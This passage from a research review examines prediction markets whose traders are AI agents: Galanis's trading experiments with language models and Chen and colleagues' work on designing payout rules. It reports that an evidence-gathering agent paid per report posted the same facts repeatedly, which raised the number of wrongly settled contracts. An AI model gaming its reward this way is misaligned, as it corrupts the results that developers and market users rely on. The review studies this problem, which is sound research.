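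She is therefore safe only if later traders understand what she knew. The design makes honesty the best strategy under assumptions close to those for ordinary markets. Brown and McCormick conclude that one of these assumptions is essential, namely that all traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. Copies of one model might satisfy this condition better than people do, but they would also share the model's mistakes and pay each other for agreeing on them. When a question has no other answer, the market may give a developer a careful opinion to train on, but that opinion is not ground truth.

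### When the traders are agents

Unlike a correct settlement, prices and profits mean different things depending on who traded, which matters to developers who use them as rewards or as a standard to beat.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 small markets in which three language models traded a yes-or-no contract. The traders held different clues that together revealed the answer, so ideal traders would have driven the price of the correct side to $1. The median price was close to $1 in the two easier kinds of puzzle and 73 cents in a harder kind. It was 50 cents, no better than a coin flip, in the hardest kind, where traders had to work out what others knew about each other's clues.

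Galanis later ran 576 more markets with three of the best models of April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better on the three easier kinds but not on the hardest, where prices that had strongly favored the wrong outcome were now near 50 cents. Better models have since been released and may improve on this. A price of 50 cents in a market of agents could mean either that the event is about as likely as not or that the traders failed to combine what they knew.

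Profit is even harder to interpret. In the same experiment, an agent's profit rose with its own score on a general test of ability but fell as the average ability of its group rose. An agent that trains on profit could therefore earn less than it did last month, even if it forecasts just as well, because its competitors have improved. Chen and colleagues cite a similar pattern in share trading, where GPT-4 could predict returns from company news but the advantage shrank as more traders used language models.

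They mainly argue that a market's payout rule is the reward its agents learn from, so researchers should design the rule as carefully as they design the agents. They want markets in which learning agents also supply the trading money, gather evidence and help settle contracts, with all these functions designed together for the good of the whole market.

They tested this in a simulation with up to 60 contracts on whether datasets would be released within 12 days. Ten traders had strong agents, ten had weak ones, and ten were slow traders acting for themselves. The score was how much the final prices improved on the starting forecasts, minus half a point for each contract that settled wrongly. Designing the functions together raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69 on the same budget.

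The result most relevant to rewards came from the part of the system that gathers evidence. When the rule paid it for each report, it posted the same facts repeatedly, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.8 to 2.2 per simulated world. In a smaller trial, Claude models read the news on behalf of traders. When the rule paid for new evidence, traders with the stronger model, Sonnet, earned an average of 12.5 more units of simulated profit than those with the weaker one, Haiku. When it paid per report, the difference was only 2.9 units and may have been chance. The models' forecasts were almost equally accurate under both rules, so ranking the models by profit would have reflected the payment rule as much as the models themselves.

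These numbers don't carry over to real markets. Chen and colleagues chose every setting themselves, and the trial with Claude covered only six simulated worlds. Settling trades in batches, so that fast agents couldn't act first, had turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2, but in that trial, with Claude reading the news, it left them slightly worse off.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rule. This is their reply to critics who might prefer to improve and certify the agents and leave the rules alone, though they would keep existing rules wherever certified agents do well enough under them. They accept that a rule that keeps learning is harder to understand and audit, so they propose training it beforehand, fixing it for the life of each contract, and going back to a simpler rule if the benefit disappears.

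Another objection is that the proposal is ordinary market design under a new name. Chen and colleagues say its value depends on finding interactions that researchers would miss by studying each function alone. They found one between evidence gathering and settlement review, but it was the opposite of what they predicted. The gain from designing the two together shrank as evidence became more useful for settling contracts.

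Chen and colleagues argue that people will still have interests at stake even if agents become so capable that people have little to add as traders, and that people may not notice when a market serves them badly. In an Anthropic experiment they cite, one model sold a bicycle for $38 and a stronger model sold the same bicycle for $65, yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. User satisfaction would therefore have been a poor check on either agent.

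Their weakest answer is to the objection that averaging many forecasts is cheaper than running a market. They reply that a market is worth its cost when information is expensive, scattered and held by people with a reason to keep it private, but they didn't compare their market with an average. A developer whose forecasters are all cooperative programs has little of that problem, and could probably average their forecasts and save the subsidy.
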